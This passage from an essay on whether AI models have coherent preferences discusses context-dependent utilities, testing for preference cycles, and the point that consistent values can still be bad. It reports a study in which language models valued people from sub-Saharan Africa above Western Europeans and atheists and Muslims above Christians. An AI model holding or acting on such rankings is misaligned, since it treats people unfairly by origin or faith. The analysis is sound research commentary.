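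*One path to coherence*, a post on an AI-safety forum, defends descriptions of this kind for some agents. It considers an ideal predictor, a system that continues any text it receives in the most fitting way. It might continue a miser's diary by hoarding money and a monk's by giving it away. The predictor's preferences are only about which output should follow which input, so they are consistent, even though the two continuations would conflict if read as preferences about money. An agent with a preference cycle could likewise become coherent without changing its behaviour, by making its utility depend on the context. The post argues that this may be the simplest route to coherence for a model trained to predict text, because forcing it to have fixed preferences about the world would conflict with many of the conditional preferences it already has.

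This is a reasonable defence of context-dependent behaviour and a warning against calling a model irrational because it plays different characters. But the post concedes that an agent with this kind of coherence still loses resources whenever someone exploits the cycle, and that in competition, agents that protect their resources will tend to displace it. The agent's utility also ranks outputs given inputs, so an observer can't learn from it whether the system values money, lives or anything else outside the text.

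If an observer lists the relevant contexts before collecting any choices, preferences can depend on context and still fail a test of coherence. With ten roles, 500 outcomes become 5,000 combinations of outcome and role, but each outcome can still be compared with the 499 others in the same role, so cycles remain possible. If the results suggest a distinction that wasn't on the list, such as regret at giving up a guaranteed prize, the observer can add it and test whether it predicts new choices.

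### Coherent preferences for bad outcomes

Even a utility that passed every test and guided everything a model did could be bad. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise, expected-utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. An agent that wanted as much suffering as possible could satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

The models in the June study are a milder example. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that they mostly ranked outcomes sensibly, placing more lives above fewer and elephants above cockroaches. But they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. These preferences were part of the rankings that predicted held-out choices so well, and they would be no fairer if they were more consistent.

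The utility also leaves out the reasons behind a ranking. A model might favour people from poorer countries because it gives priority to the worst off, because it assumes they have fewer other sources of help, or because of an accident of its training. All three could produce the same numbers, but each calls for a different correction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge a system by the standards appropriate to its role instead of by preferences alone. Even if its choices were consistent, a system that helps to allocate medical aid might have to give reasons for its priorities that the people affected could accept.
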